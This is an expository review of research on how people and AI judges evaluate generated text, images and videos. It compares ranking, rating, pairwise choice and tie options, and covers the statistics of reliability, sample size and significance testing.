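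The overall order of the 13 qualities was similar across formats, which suggests that a change of format seldom reverses large differences. That is reassuring for anyone who only wants to rank systems. But hundreds of people answered in each format, and a typical user study has a few dozen raters at most. Close results may still depend on the format, since the few qualities that changed places mostly had similar averages.

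The main argument for ranking values applies poorly to model outputs. Value researchers defended forced choices by arguing that values conflict. For example, a parent may have to choose between encouraging obedience and independence. Two webpages by different systems do not conflict in this way, and both can be excellent. Raters of outputs also do not have the same reasons to score everything highly. Few people will say that honesty is unimportant, but they readily give a low score to a page that fails to load.

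Research on joint evaluation applies more directly to model outputs, because webpages and summaries also combine obvious faults with qualities that are hard to judge alone. A side-by-side study gives more weight to the qualities that are hard to judge alone, which is an advantage if they matter, as the number of entries in a dictionary surely does. It can also exaggerate differences that nobody would notice in ordinary use.

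Hsee and Zhang (2004) argued in *Distinction Bias* that people often compare options side by side when choosing but then experience only the one they chose. Anvari and colleagues (2021) repeated two of Hsee and Zhang's experiments in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*. In one, people who compared an author's possible sales, such as 80 and 160 books, expected a bigger difference in happiness than people who each considered a single figure. FORRT's catalogue of repeated experiments lists the overall outcome as mixed in its entry *Distinction Bias*.

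Visitors to a research project's webpage are in a similar position to the people who considered one figure. They see only one of the eight versions of the page, so a slightly crooked image that moved that version down several places in a ranking may not bother them.

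## Experiments that compare ranking with rating on generated outputs

Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, surveyed papers on automatic summarization from 2017 to 2019 and counted 95 studies with human judges. Of these, 43 used Likert ratings, 14 pairwise choices, 9 rankings and 9 best-worst choices. Teams that evaluate generated text seldom compare such formats directly, but a few researchers have done so by having people judge the same outputs in more than one way.

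### Ranking summaries for coherence and repetition

Steen and Markert compared ranking with rating on summaries of 100 news articles, with five summaries per article. Four came from summarization programs, and the fifth was the reference summary supplied with the article. The strongest program, BART, dated from 2020. Much better summarizers now exist, but the experiment is still useful as evidence about raters.

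Annotators judged the summaries on coherence and repetition. The researchers left out fluency because people could hardly distinguish recent programs by how fluently they wrote. For each quality, they ran one study in which annotators scored every summary from 1 to 7, and another in which annotators ranked the five summaries of each article from best to worst, without ties. They divided the articles into 20 blocks of five. Three annotators judged all 25 summaries in a block, and nobody judged more than one block, so each study had 60 annotators and 1,500 judgements.

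The researchers measured reliability in two ways. Krippendorff's alpha measures how well annotators agreed about individual summaries, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For split-half reliability, they randomly divided the judgements into two halves with no annotators or articles in common and correlated the two halves' system averages. They repeated this 1,000 times and averaged the correlations.

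| Quality and format | Krippendorff's alpha | Split-half reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence, rating | 0.22 | 0.96 |
| Coherence, ranking | 0.43 | 0.98 |
| Repetition, rating | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| Repetition, ranking | 0.18 | 0.91 |

Ranking was more reliable than rating for coherence but less reliable for repetition, apparently because the summaries differed more in coherence. Coherence scores were spread across the scale, while most repetition scores were a 7, meaning that the summary did not repeat itself at all. Annotators who rated could give a 7 to all five summaries of an article, but those who ranked had to put them in order even when they were equally unrepetitive. Steen and Markert suspect that this order was partly arbitrary, and some annotators told them that the lack of repetition made the summaries hard to rank.

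These ratings clustered at the top because most of the summaries were equally good. A ceiling effect like this usually counts against ratings, but here the ratings recorded a real similarity in quality that the ranking format could not.

The average ranks fit this explanation. They ran from 1.73 to 4.11 for coherence but only from 2.41 to 3.51 for repetition, which is less than half the range. The range of the average ratings narrowed much less, from 1.73 points for coherence to 1.26 for repetition. Most annotators saw no repetition, so strong but opposite opinions are unlikely to have narrowed the ranks.

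Ranking and rating put the systems in nearly the same order. For repetition, the order of all five was identical, though more of them were statistically indistinguishable under ranking. For coherence, only the reference summaries and one program changed places, and the difference between them was not significant in either format.

Alpha also overstates how much ranking helped with coherence, because it counts differences in strictness as disagreement. Suppose one rater gives four summaries 7, 6, 5 and 4, and a stricter rater gives them 5, 4, 3 and 2. Both put the summaries in the same order, so their rankings have an alpha of 1. Treated as ratings on an evenly spaced scale, their answers have an alpha of 0.22, coincidentally the same as the coherence ratings. Ranking can therefore raise alpha just by removing differences in strictness, even if the raters distinguish the summaries no better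 than before.

Split-half reliability is a fairer test, because every annotator judged all five systems and a strict one lowered all the averages equally. Ranking raised it only from 0.96 to 0.98 for coherence. That gain is still worthwhile, because by the Spearman-Brown formula, which relates reliability to the amount of data, a study at 0.96 would need about twice as many judgements to reach 0.98. For repetition, ranking scored 0.91 and rating 0.95, so ranking would need nearly twice as many judgements to match rating. These estimates are rough because they rest on correlations across only five systems.

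Ranking also took annotators less time, so for coherence it gave more reliable results than rating for the same number of hours. For repetition, ranking did worse than rating in small studies but did as well in larger ones.

Besides being barred from giving ties, annotators who ranked saw all five summaries of an article together, while those who rated saw one at a time. Seeing the summaries side by side could explain all of the improvement for coherence. It should not make repetition harder to notice, though, so the ban on ties is a more likely cause of the poorer result for repetition. Steen and Markert call their evidence preliminary and suggest that ratings may suit qualities on which many summaries are similar.

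### Comparing outputs without banning ties

Other experiments let raters compare outputs side by side and still declare a tie, so any improvement in them cannot come from a forced order. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, went furthest in separating what raters see from how they answer. They used professional translators and three formats:

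- In the separate format, annotators saw one translation and marked each error with its type and severity, and the researchers computed a score from the errors.
- In side-by-side marking, annotators marked errors in the same way but saw two translations of the same text together.
- In side-by-side choice, annotators marked no errors and said which translation was better or much better, or that the two were about the same.

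The same three annotators judged each translation in all three formats. The researchers chose pairs of systems that an automatic measure had scored as similar in quality, which made the task hard. They then worked out which translation each annotator preferred in each pair, counting equal error scores as a tie.

| | Separate marking | Side-by-side marking | Side-by-side choice |
|---|---|---|---|
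| Alpha, Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Alpha, English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese to English | 7.4% | 16.6% | 18.6% |
| Ties, English to German | 6.9% | 11.5% | 16.2% |

Agreement was higher in both side-by-side formats, but most of the gains were very small, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that agreement did not rise significantly among these experts. The only sizeable gain was in side-by-side marking of German translations.

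Ties increased much more clearly. When two systems make the same mistake, annotators should mark it in both translations. For Chinese to English, annotators marked the same stretch of text consistently 27% of the time when they saw the translations separately and 68% of the time when they saw them together. For English to German, the rates were 45% and 79%. Separate scoring had therefore created differences between translations that shared the same faults, and the side-by-side view removed many of those differences. A ban on ties would have forced annotators to introduce new ones.

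Part of the improvement may have come from the annotators' experience, since the separate annotations date from 2023 and the others from 2024. Consistency also rose, though by less, for pairs of translations that annotators never saw together. Song and colleagues think making comparisons may have sharpened the annotators' general standards.

All three formats ranked the systems in the same order for all five Chinese-to-English pairs and for four of the five English-to-German pairs. In the remaining pair, side-by-side choice favoured the system that the two error-marking formats placed second, but the difference was not significant. Annotators judged those two systems' translations to be about the same in 37% of their choices. Side-by-side choice also cost about a third less than separate error marking, so it would suit a team that only needs to know which system is better.

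Belz and Kow reported larger benefits from comparison in *Comparing Rating Scales and Preference Judgements in Language Evaluation* (2010). They ran three pairs of experiments, on references to people in Wikipedia articles, weather forecasts, and descriptions of pictured furniture and faces. In one experiment in each pair, evaluators rated single texts. In the other, they saw two texts and moved a slider towards the one they preferred, further for a stronger preference. They could also tick a box to confirm that they had no preference.

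The table shows agreement as Kendall's W, and how many pairs of systems differed significantly.

| Texts and quality | W, ratings | W, preferences | Significant differences, ratings | Significant differences, preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| References to people, clarity | 0.54 | 0.72 | 19 of 45 | 26 of 45 |
| References to people, fluency | 0.76 | 0.73 | 27 of 45 | 24 of 45 |
| Weather forecasts, clarity | 0.50 | 0.63 | 24 of 55 | 34 of 55 |
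| Weather forecasts, readability | 0.53 | 0.54 | 23 of 55 | 32 of 55 |
| Picture descriptions, clarity | 0.47 | 0.57 | 7 of 28 | 19 of 28 |
| Picture descriptions, fluency | 0.68 | 0.65 | 15 of 28 | 22 of 28 |

Preference experiments found a larger number of significant differences than rating experiments in five of the six comparisons, partly because they had more data. They had 2.5 times as many trials for weather forecasts and 3.5 times as many for picture descriptions. Only the experiments on references to people had equal numbers of trials, 300 each, and in those, preferences did better on clarity and slightly worse on fluency. Evaluators in those experiments compared each system only with the human-written original, which may also have weakened the preference version.

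The agreement figures depend less on the number of trials, and they improved consistently only for clarity. Belz and Kow suggest that evaluators found clarity harder to rate than fluency. It may be hard to decide whether a description deserves a 3 or a 4 for clarity, but easier to see which of two is clearer. Hsee's dictionary shoppers similarly found the number of entries hard to judge without a second dictionary for comparison.

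*To Rate or Not To Rate* (Wolfert et al., 2021) compared pairwise choices with ratings on videos of a talking avatar whose gestures came from three versions of a program. Each of 100 online participants judged ten pairs of videos in both formats. For the choices, they picked the video with the more human-like movements or said that the two were equal. For the ratings, they scored how human-like each avatar was from 1 to 5. The study counterbalanced which format came first.

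For the average of 12 participants, reliability was 0.77 with choices and 0.62 with ratings. This measure puts ratings at a disadvantage because it also counts differences in how strictly participants rate as disagreement. Participants took about 25 seconds per pair to choose and about 31 to rate, but part of that gap may exist because they could play both videos at once only when choosing. Both formats led to the same conclusion about which versions of the program differed most.

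For individual videos, however, the rank correlation between the formats was only about 0.45. Some of the mismatch must be noise, because neither set of averages was fully reliable. The two questions also differ, since a dull video can be chosen over a worse one and still deserve a low rating.

In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight people judged how well captions matched images. They were faster and agreed better on average when comparing captions than when rating them. With so few raters, the study adds only a little to the earlier evidence for comparisons.

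### How often the formats contradict each other

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected human ratings, from 1 to 7, of responses written by a language model and, separately, choices between pairs of the same responses, with "equal" as an option. It then converted the ratings into preferences by checking which response in each pair had the higher score. In 500 comparisons, the preferences from the two formats differed 59.4% of the time.

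| Result of the two formats | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|
| Same response preferred in both | 27.3% |
| Tie in both | 13.3% |
| Tie in ratings, preference in choices | 27.5% |
| Preference in ratings, tie in choices | 17.5% |
| Opposite preferences | 14.2% |

Most of the disagreement involves a tie in only one format. Outright reversals make up 14.2% of comparisons, or about a third of those in which both formats produced a winner. People also disagree with each other when they all use the same format. Bansal and colleagues measured this by comparing one person's choices with the majority choice of three others, giving a full point for a match and half a point if only one side said "equal". Agreement was 62.7%. Under the same scoring rule, agreement between the ratings and choices in the table is 63.1%, so on this rough comparison, switching formats caused about as much disagreement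 as switching people.

Some of the contradictions seem to come from the format. When asked to explain their answers, annotators who compared one pair of responses said they preferred the second for its density and found the first dull. Those who rated the responses marked the second down for being dense and not following the instructions. Annotators may look for differences when they see two responses and check the response against the task when they see only one.

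The format also affected a comparison of systems. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on choices, both made by GPT-3.5-Turbo, a language model from OpenAI. They used each reward model to pick the best of 64 responses, and measured how often people preferred the picks to the responses of an older OpenAI model. When people chose directly between responses, picks by the choice-trained model had a win rate 11.2 percentage points above that of unselected responses, compared with 5.3 points for the rating-trained model. When people rated the responses, the gains were 4.3 points for the choice-trained model and 5.0 for the rating-trained one. With only 553 test instructions, that 0.7-point difference could easily be chance, so the experiment shows that direct choices separated the two systems and ratings did not, but not that ratings reversed their order.

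Popp, Keck and colleagues compared six methods in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?* Two were based on spoken or written comments, and the other four produced scores for four language models, all from 2024 or earlier. Each model answered the same question about a short text 20 times, and the researchers kept one good and one bad answer from each. Five people used each method. Those who made best-worst choices judged only honesty and comprehensibility, while the others also judged eight more specific qualities. The table gives the models' total scores, but the scales differ between methods.

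| Method | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 5 | GPT-4 (3.94) | Llama 2 (2.89) | Luminous (2.81) | Mistral (2.72) |
| Yes or no for each quality | GPT-4 (77) | Llama 2 (53) | Luminous (51) | Mistral (46) |
| Pairwise choice | GPT-4 (333) | Luminous (249) | Llama 2 (226) | Mistral (215) |
| Best-worst choice | GPT-4 (44) | Mistral (−6) | Llama 2 (−15) | Luminous (−23) |

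GPT-4 came first every time because both of its answers were decent. The other three models each had one very bad answer, and Luminous's consisted of little more than the letters A to E. Any sensible method would show a difference that large. The other three models were within 0.17 points of each other on the five-point scale, and their order changed with the method.

The methods may not have caused those changes, because a different group of five people used each one. Two groups of five using the same method might well have disagreed about three such similar models. Popp and colleagues say that the study was too small for meaningful comparisons between the models.

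They also estimated that comparing the models properly would take 32 people with ratings, 285 with best-worst choices and 299 with pairwise choices. These estimates depend on effects measured with five people, so they may be far off. Still, they run against the general trend in favour of comparisons. The participants' comments suggest one reason. The pairwise version had 28 pairs and took an hour on average, more than twice as long as the ratings, and some people resorted to skimming. Those who made best-worst choices complained less about repetition and more about how hard it was to choose the best and worst texts.

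### Sorting into tiers before ranking

*From "Help" to Helpful* (Steigerwald and Albrecht, 2026) combines ranking and rating to compare how well eleven language models write subject lines for emails to an online counselling service, where clients often write only "Help" or "Problem" as the subject. Experienced counsellors made up 23 realistic email threads in German, and each model wrote a subject line of up to six words for every thread.

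Assessors found it overwhelming to rank all eleven lines at once, so the researchers had them sort each email's lines into three tiers (Good, Fair and Poor) and then rank the lines within each tier. A tier typically held three or four lines. Joining the three rankings end to end gives every line a rank from 1 to 11. This improves on a plain ranking because it also records roughly how good each line is and allows all eleven to be Good.

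GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo tied at the top, each with 73% of its ratings in the Good tier. Their average ranks were 3.21 and 3.46, and Steigerwald and Albrecht conclude that ranking broke the tie in favour of GPT-4o. The evidence for this is weak, partly because of how they selected the data.

The assessors' agreement on tiers was too low at first, so the researchers kept only the subject lines that at least six of the nine assessors had put in the same tier. This removed 116 of the 253 lines and raised alpha to 0.70. GPT-4o then had lines for 15 emails and GPT-3.5 Turbo had lines for 11, and these were not necessarily the same emails. A line's rank depends on the lines it is ranked against, so a model could get a worse average just because the other lines for its remaining emails were better.

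The gap of 0.25 is also small for so few emails, and Steigerwald and Albrecht report no significance test for it. If a model's average rank typically varies by only one place from email to email, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.4, with 15 emails for one model and 11 for the other. A gap of 0.25 could easily arise by chance between two equally good models. Both models had a median rank of 3.

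Four of the nine assessors were AI systems from OpenAI, which also made both of the leading models. The averages combine the AI assessors' judgements with those of five counselling professionals, so they do not show which model the counsellors preferred.

Across the eleven models, the share of Good ratings and the average rank had a correlation of −0.97 (negative because a lower rank is better). Steigerwald and Albrecht take this as confirmation that the two methods measure the same quality, but note that they expected a strong correlation because assessors ranked the lines within each tier. This procedure places every Good line above every Fair one, which made a strong correlation almost certain.

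A simple calculation shows how much of the ranking comes from the tiers. Suppose an assessor puts four lines in Good, four in Fair and three in Poor, which is close to the study's average, and then orders each tier at random. A Good line will have an average rank of 2.5, a Fair line 6.5 and a Poor line 10. Steigerwald and Albrecht give enough detail to apply these values to seven of the models, and each result is within about half a place of the model's actual average rank, even though the calculation ignores how the assessors ordered lines within each tier.

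The tiers may explain the gap in average rank between the top two models, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both had the same share of Good ratings, but the remaining 27% could be split differently between Fair and Poor. If GPT-3.5 Turbo had 7 percentage points more Poor ratings than GPT-4o and 7 fewer Fair ones, that alone would worsen its average rank by about 0.25. Another pair of models tied at 54% Good and had average ranks of 4.26 and 5.19. One had 12% Poor ratings and the other 22%, so an average over all three tiers would have separated them without the rankings.

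Steigerwald and Albrecht conclude that tiers are generally enough for this task and that ranking should be used only to break ties when models are close. The first conclusion fits their data well, but the second needs a test in which assessors rank the close models' outputs for the same emails, with ties allowed.

### When a forced order helps and when it adds noise

Ranking without ties seems to help when raters can see finer differences than they can record on the rating scale, as was probably the case for coherence. Two summaries that both deserve a 5 out of 7 may still differ in how well their sentences connect, and a reader who sees them side by side can often tell which is better. Ranking also helps when raters have no clear standard for a score, as with clarity in Belz and Kow's experiments.

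Requiring unique scores adds noise when the scale is already fine enough and the outputs really are alike. This is especially likely when a quality is the absence of a fault, because many outputs can be completely free of the fault and so tie. Repetition is one such fault, and spelling mistakes or broken links would probably behave the same way.

The right format for measuring a given quality can therefore change as systems improve. In 2021, Steen and Markert did not compare summarizers on fluency because the systems were already so fluent. If current systems nearly always write coherent summaries, a new study of coherence might produce results like those of the earlier study of repetition, with most ratings at the top of the scale and rankings based partly on guesses.

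In the data from Bansal and colleagues, people expressed a preference in about two thirds of the pairs that had tied on ratings. Researchers cannot tell from ratings alone whether such ties hide a shared preference, but a small pilot could help by showing raters the tied outputs side by side with a "no preference" option. If different raters mostly prefer the same output in a pair, the rating scale was too coarse. If their preferences split evenly, a forced ranking would record guesses or differences of taste.

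Ranking also gets harder as the number of outputs grows. Five short summaries were manageable in a single ranking, but eleven subject lines of at most six words each were not. Long outputs presumably make the task even harder.

### Why agreement does not make a judgement valid

Most of these studies evaluate a format by how well raters agree. Agreement matters because judgements that vary at random cannot measure anything well, but it does not establish validity, since raters can agree without judging what the researchers care about.

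In the counselling study, the four AI assessors agreed with one another more than the five counsellors did, with an average Kendall's tau (a rank correlation) of 0.68 against 0.54. That doesn't make them better judges of whether a subject line would help a counsellor, since their agreement may come from similar training and habits. Steigerwald and Albrecht argue that the counsellors disagree because their professional experience differs, and that the counsellors' judgement should come first. The filter on subject lines also raised agreement without improving any judgements, because it only removed lines that people had disagreed about.

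Ranking can similarly raise agreement by discarding information about how good each output is. Wolfert and colleagues warn that "being 'better' is not always the same as being 'good'". If one program's gestures are poor and another's are terrible, raters will agree almost perfectly about which is better, but the result won't show whether either is fit to use. Ratings of the same videos may produce less agreement and still be a better measure of fitness for use.

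To test validity, Popp and colleagues compared the judgements with each text's similarity in meaning to a reference answer, as measured by a language model. All four scoring methods had similar correlations with this measure, between 0.55 and 0.64, so the test gave little reason to prefer any of them. The test was also easy, because several of the eight texts were almost unreadable and any method would have put them near the bottom.

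A better test would use the outputs for their intended purpose. For subject lines, researchers could give counsellors a full inbox labelled with each model's lines and measure how quickly and accurately they find the urgent cases. They could then check whether the tiers or the ranks predicted the results more accurately.

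## Small differences, guesses and the number of judgements needed

Unique scores look the same whether a rater has a faint preference or is guessing, but studies with a tie option show how often raters see no difference. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed chatbots and can declare a tie. Among pairs of chatbots with at least 200 decisive votes (votes for one answer or the other), the median share of ties was 11.4%. Among near-even pairs, where the stronger chatbot won at most 60% of the decisive votes, the median was 21.1%.

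Ties were most common where the chatbots were closest, which is also where a forced order is most likely to decide which one comes out ahead. If ties came only from careless or cautious voters, they would be about equally common in every pair. But even in the near-even pairs, nearly four fifths of the votes were decisive. Most voters had a preference, and the results were close because voters disagreed. The 21.1% figure is rough, since only six of the 34 pairs in Lee's main analysis were near-even. Close results were more common in votes on computer code, where 27 of 66 pairs of models were near-even, though some of those pairs had as few as ten decisive votes.

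Some of the disagreement comes from the outputs, because a language model can write a different answer each time. In *Compare without Despair*, Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta (2024) had pairs of models summarize the same text five times each. Raters then compared five pairs of summaries and could answer "no preference". On 100 news articles, they picked the same model in all five comparisons 46% of the time. Coin tosses would have done so about 6% of the time, so the choices contained some information. But in more than half the cases, the preferred model depended on which summaries the rater saw. Raters were more consistent when the two models' summaries were easier to tell apart. The models, such as GPT-3.5, are now old, but any two systems of similar quality could produce the same pattern.

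### How many votes a small difference needs

Suppose a decisive vote favours the better of two systems with probability p. The margin over an even split is p − 0.5. A win rate based on n votes has a standard error of about 0.5/√n. Researchers usually call a difference significant if the observed win rate is more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%, which happens 5% of the time when the systems are equal.

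A study that should detect a real difference 90% of the time needs some room beyond that threshold, because the observed win rate may fall below the true one. The extra room is 1.28 standard errors, so the margin has to be 3.24 standard errors in total. Solving for n gives

n ≈ 3.24² / (4 × margin²) ≈ 2.63 / margin².

| True win rate | Margin | Decisive votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.05 | about 1,050 |
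| 56% | 0.06 | 731 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 263 |
| 70% | 0.20 | 66 |
| 82% | 0.32 | 26 |

Halving the margin between two systems quadruples the number of votes needed to detect it. The median pair in Lee's Chatbot Arena data had a win rate of about 82%, so 26 votes would have been enough to detect the difference. A small user study can therefore find large differences but has little chance of finding small ones. As Lee points out, an inconclusive result from such a study is not evidence that two systems are equal.

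Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive votes to estimate the margin, and the figure of 731 comes from an example in which a pilot of 50 gives a win rate of 56%. That pilot would be a poor guide because its standard error is about seven percentage points, more than the six-point margin, so the true win rate could easily be 50% or 63%. It is safer to decide what margin would matter in practice and calculate the number of votes from that.

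### Why dropping ties is a best case

Lee's formula counts only decisive votes and discards ties, so its numbers are a best case. If 21.1% of answers are ties, raters have to make about 926 comparisons to produce 731 decisive votes.

Without a tie option, those raters would have to pick a winner every time. If they guessed whenever they would have declared a tie, the guesses would split about evenly and lower the win rate from 56% to 54.7%. The study would then need about 1,174 comparisons. Lee did a similar calculation for the closer pairs in the data, counting each tie as half a win for each side. The number of judgements needed rose by about 60%, from 186 to 300.

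Banning ties can also reduce the number of comparisons needed if the forced answers are better than guesses. In this example, the number is the same with or without ties when the forced answers favour the better system by about 53 to 47. If they favour it by 56 to 44, like the other votes, 731 comparisons are enough. As a rule of thumb, banning ties helps when the forced answers favour the better system at least half as strongly as the voluntary ones. This assumes that the tie option does not change how raters answer when they have a preference.

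### What forced answers contain

An AI judge's forced answers can be much better than guesses. In *GenArena* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a model compared pairs of generated images that people had already compared. On pairs where people had a preference, the model agreed with them 54.9% of the time when it could declare a tie and 83.9% when it could not. When ties were allowed, it called nearly 40% of these pairs ties and picked the wrong image in 6% or 7%. If its other answers stayed the same, about three quarters of the answers that replaced ties matched people's preferences.

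This comparison favours forced choice because it leaves out the pairs that people had called ties. On those pairs, a forced choice can never be right, while the judge with a tie option agreed with people 65.4% of the time. Li and colleagues still allow for ties. They ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the images, and record a tie if the answers conflict.

People may use a tie button more carefully than a model does. *WORLDJEN* (Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits, 2026) provides some evidence about people's forced choices. Seven annotators compared 750 pairs of videos from six models, with no tie option. One annotator, a co-author, judged all 750 pairs twice and chose the same video 89.7% of the time. A habit of picking the left-hand video cannot explain this consistency, because the study shuffled the sides each time.

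A random guess would match the annotator's earlier choice half the time. If this annotator guessed on some pairs and repeated their earlier choice on the rest, guesses made up about a fifth of the answers. The share could be higher if the annotator remembered some of the videos. Agreement between different annotators was only 66.9%, so many forced choices were probably stable preferences that other people did not share.

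The argument against forced ranking is that it hides cases where annotators see no difference, as it did when they ranked summaries for repetition. A company deciding whether to switch to a cheaper system may mainly want to know how often this happens.

### When compulsory labels change the order

Forcing raters to pick one answer can also mislead researchers who are choosing an AI judge. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, studied tasks in which more than one label may be reasonable. For example, a rater may think a comment could fairly be labelled either toxic or not toxic, but the form accepts only one answer.

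Suppose people in this position usually choose "not toxic", while an AI judge that understands the comments just as they do usually chooses "toxic". Measured against these compulsory labels, the judge will look inaccurate, and it may rank below a judge that understands the comments less well but usually answers "not toxic" when in doubt.

Guerdan and colleagues compared five AI judges on a set of online comments. They used the usual method of picking the judge that most often matches the majority label. They then checked how often that judge would make the same decision to allow or block a comment as people would if they could give every answer they found reasonable. The dataset did not contain those fuller answers, so the researchers had to assume how many people who did not choose "toxic" would also have found that label reasonable.

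When they assumed 30%, the judge picked by the usual method agreed with people on 55% of comments and the best judge agreed on 84%, so the chosen judge did about 34% worse. When they assumed 20% or less, the usual method picked the best judge. The case study shows that compulsory labels can change how the judges rank, but not how often this happens.

Their simulations also suggest that a neutral answer can reduce the number of labels needed. With a "maybe" option, one label per item worked as well for choosing judges as three compulsory labels without it. These raters were labelling single items, so the numbers do not carry over to unique scores. But a rater who must rank two equal webpages has a similar problem, and an AI judge may break such ties differently from people.

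### "Slightly better" and "both bad"

Inbasekar and colleagues used a compromise between forcing a choice and allowing ties. Annotators said whether the video they preferred was much, clearly or slightly better, and "slightly better" also served as a best guess when they could hardly tell the videos apart. This scale records the direction of weak preferences and marks them as weak, so researchers can check whether a ranking changes without them, although they can't tell faint preferences from guesses.

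Three annotators who judged the same 750 pairs also used the labels very differently. One called the preferred video "much better" in 56.5% of pairs, another in 37.5%, and the third in 5.2%. Their use of "slightly better" ranged from 17.6% to 40.9%. The model ranking used only which video each annotator preferred, so these differences did not affect it, but a best guess counted as much as a strong preference.

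*VibeVideoBench* (Diao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI agents that make videos by writing code. People compared two videos made for the same task and could choose either one, a tie or "both bad". The "both bad" option helps because a plain tie does not show whether two videos are equally good or equally poor. Unique scores also do not show how good the whole group is.

Diao and colleagues ranked the agents using decisive votes only, so the "both bad" answers did not affect the ranking. But those answers revealed a weakness in the AI judges that also scored the videos. The judges gave pairs that people had called "both bad" an average of 3.81 out of 5, the same as other pairs. Rankings alone would have hidden this, because the judges ranked the nine agents almost exactly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

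In the study, small differences between the AI judges' average scores predicted people's preferences only a little better than guessing. When two videos' scores differed by less than 0.2, the judges and people preferred the same video 63% of the time. When the scores differed by at least half a point, they agreed 86% of the time.

A study with unique scores could use the same ideas by letting raters mark neighbouring pages they think are equally good and say which pages in the group are not good enough to publish.

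### Why 800 judgements may be worth only 271

The formula for the number of votes assumes that the votes are independent, as if a new person compared new outputs each time. In Lee's data, nearly every vote on each pair of chatbots concerned a different question. In most user studies, however, a few raters each judge many groups, and they often see the same outputs as one another.

Because the ranks in a group always add up to the same total, the scores within it depend on each other, but this only slightly affects comparisons between systems. With eight systems, treating the ranks as independent makes the standard error of the difference between two average ranks about 6% too small.

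Repeated judgements by the same rater can have a much larger effect, because someone who likes dense pages, for example, may favour the same system every time. If each rater makes m judgements and any two judgements by the same rater have a correlation of r, the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be with independent judgements.

Suppose 20 raters each compare two systems 40 times. The resulting 800 judgements would be enough to detect a win rate of 56% if they were independent. But if judgements by the same rater have a correlation of 0.05, the variance of the estimated win rate is 2.95 times as large, so the 800 judgements are equivalent to only about 271 independent ones. More comparisons by the same 20 raters could never raise that figure above 400, so going beyond it would require more raters.

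Shared outputs cause a similar problem. If a system produces a broken page for one paper, all 20 raters will mark it down, which gives 20 low scores but only one piece of evidence about how often the system breaks. A study therefore needs a reasonable number of inputs as well as raters.

Published error margins do not always account for a few annotators casting most of the votes. Inbasekar and colleagues calculated theirs by repeatedly drawing random samples from the individual votes, although three of the seven annotators had cast 83% of them. Their margins are therefore probably too narrow for conclusions about people in general.

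### False positives in simulated studies

Steen and Markert simulated ratings to measure how often such dependence leads to false conclusions. They fitted a statistical model to their ratings of summaries, then used it to generate artificial ratings for systems that were equally good on average. The simulated annotators still varied in strictness and in which systems they preferred, and the systems did better on some documents than on others.

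Each simulated study had 100 documents and three ratings per summary, but the number of annotators ranged from 3 to 300. The researchers ran 2,000 studies for each design and analyzed them with two common methods, the t-test and a randomization test. Both should find a false difference in only 5% of studies.

With three annotators who each rated everything, the tests found a false difference in about 40% of studies, eight times the intended 5%. With 60 annotators, the rate was still around 8%. It fell to 5% only when each annotator judged one document and the researchers averaged the ratings for each document before testing.

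The simulation used ratings, but switching to rankings would not remove the problem. Differences in strictness cancel out when every annotator rates every system, so the false differences must have come mainly from annotators who preferred particular systems and from documents that suited particular systems. Both would affect rankings too.

Readers often cannot tell how serious the problem is in a published study. Of the 95 summarization studies in Steen and Markert's survey, 47 reported no statistical test, and only 26 fully described how many annotators took part and which items each one judged.

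Steen and Markert also found that a fixed number of judgements is more useful when each annotator gets different documents than when several annotators judge the same summaries. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, three labels per item were much better than one, but they needed to know how people would judge each item. For ranking systems, an opinion on a new document usually helps more than another opinion on one already judged.

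### Mixed-effects ordinal models

Steen and Markert recommend mixed-effects models, which allow for differences between raters and documents. For ratings from 1 to 7, they used an ordinal version. It assumes each summary has a hidden level of quality on a continuous scale, which six thresholds divide into the seven scores. The thresholds need not be evenly spaced, so the step from 6 to 7 can be larger than the step from 3 to 4.

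The model breaks the hidden quality into parts:

hidden quality = system + rater + document + noise.

Researchers want to know the system part. The rater part includes a person's general strictness and any liking for particular systems. The document part includes how hard an article is to summarize and whether it suits one system better than another. The model is called "mixed" because the system part is a fixed effect and the other two are random effects.

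Suppose system A leads in a study with three raters, mainly because one of them strongly prefers it. A t-test that treats that rater's 300 ratings as independent may find a significant lead. A mixed-effects model estimates how much raters differ in how they rate A. If they differ a lot, the model gives A's lead a wide margin of error, because three other raters might have produced a different result.

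Steen and Markert left their ranking data out of the simulation because this kind of model does not generate ranks. Unique scores have the same problem, because the model treats each score separately and could predict two 9s on a sheet where the rules allow only one. One alternative is the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices: first the best of eight outputs, then the best of the remaining seven, and so on. A simpler solution is to average each rater's scores for each system, then treat each rater as one data point.

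### Testing eight systems with average ranks

For plain rankings, researchers often start with the Friedman test, which checks whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. For N rankings of eight systems, whose ranks average 4.5, the test statistic is

N/6 × the sum of (average rank − 4.5)² over the eight systems.

A result above about 14.07 is significant at the 5% level. The statistic equals 7 × N × W, where N is the number of rankings and W is Kendall's measure of agreement among them. With 20 rankings, a W just over 0.10 is significant. With 200 rankings, a W just over 0.01 is enough, so a significant result can come from raters who hardly agree.

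The Friedman test shows only that some systems differ. To find out which ones, researchers can use the Nemenyi test, which gives a critical difference, the smallest gap between two average ranks that counts as significant. If raters rank eight systems at random, the difference between two systems' ranks on one sheet has a variance of 12. The average difference over N sheets has a standard error of √(12/N), which is 0.77 for 20 sheets.

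With 28 pairs of systems, at least one is likely to have a fairly large gap by chance. The Nemenyi test allows for this by multiplying the standard error by 3.031 instead of the usual 1.96.

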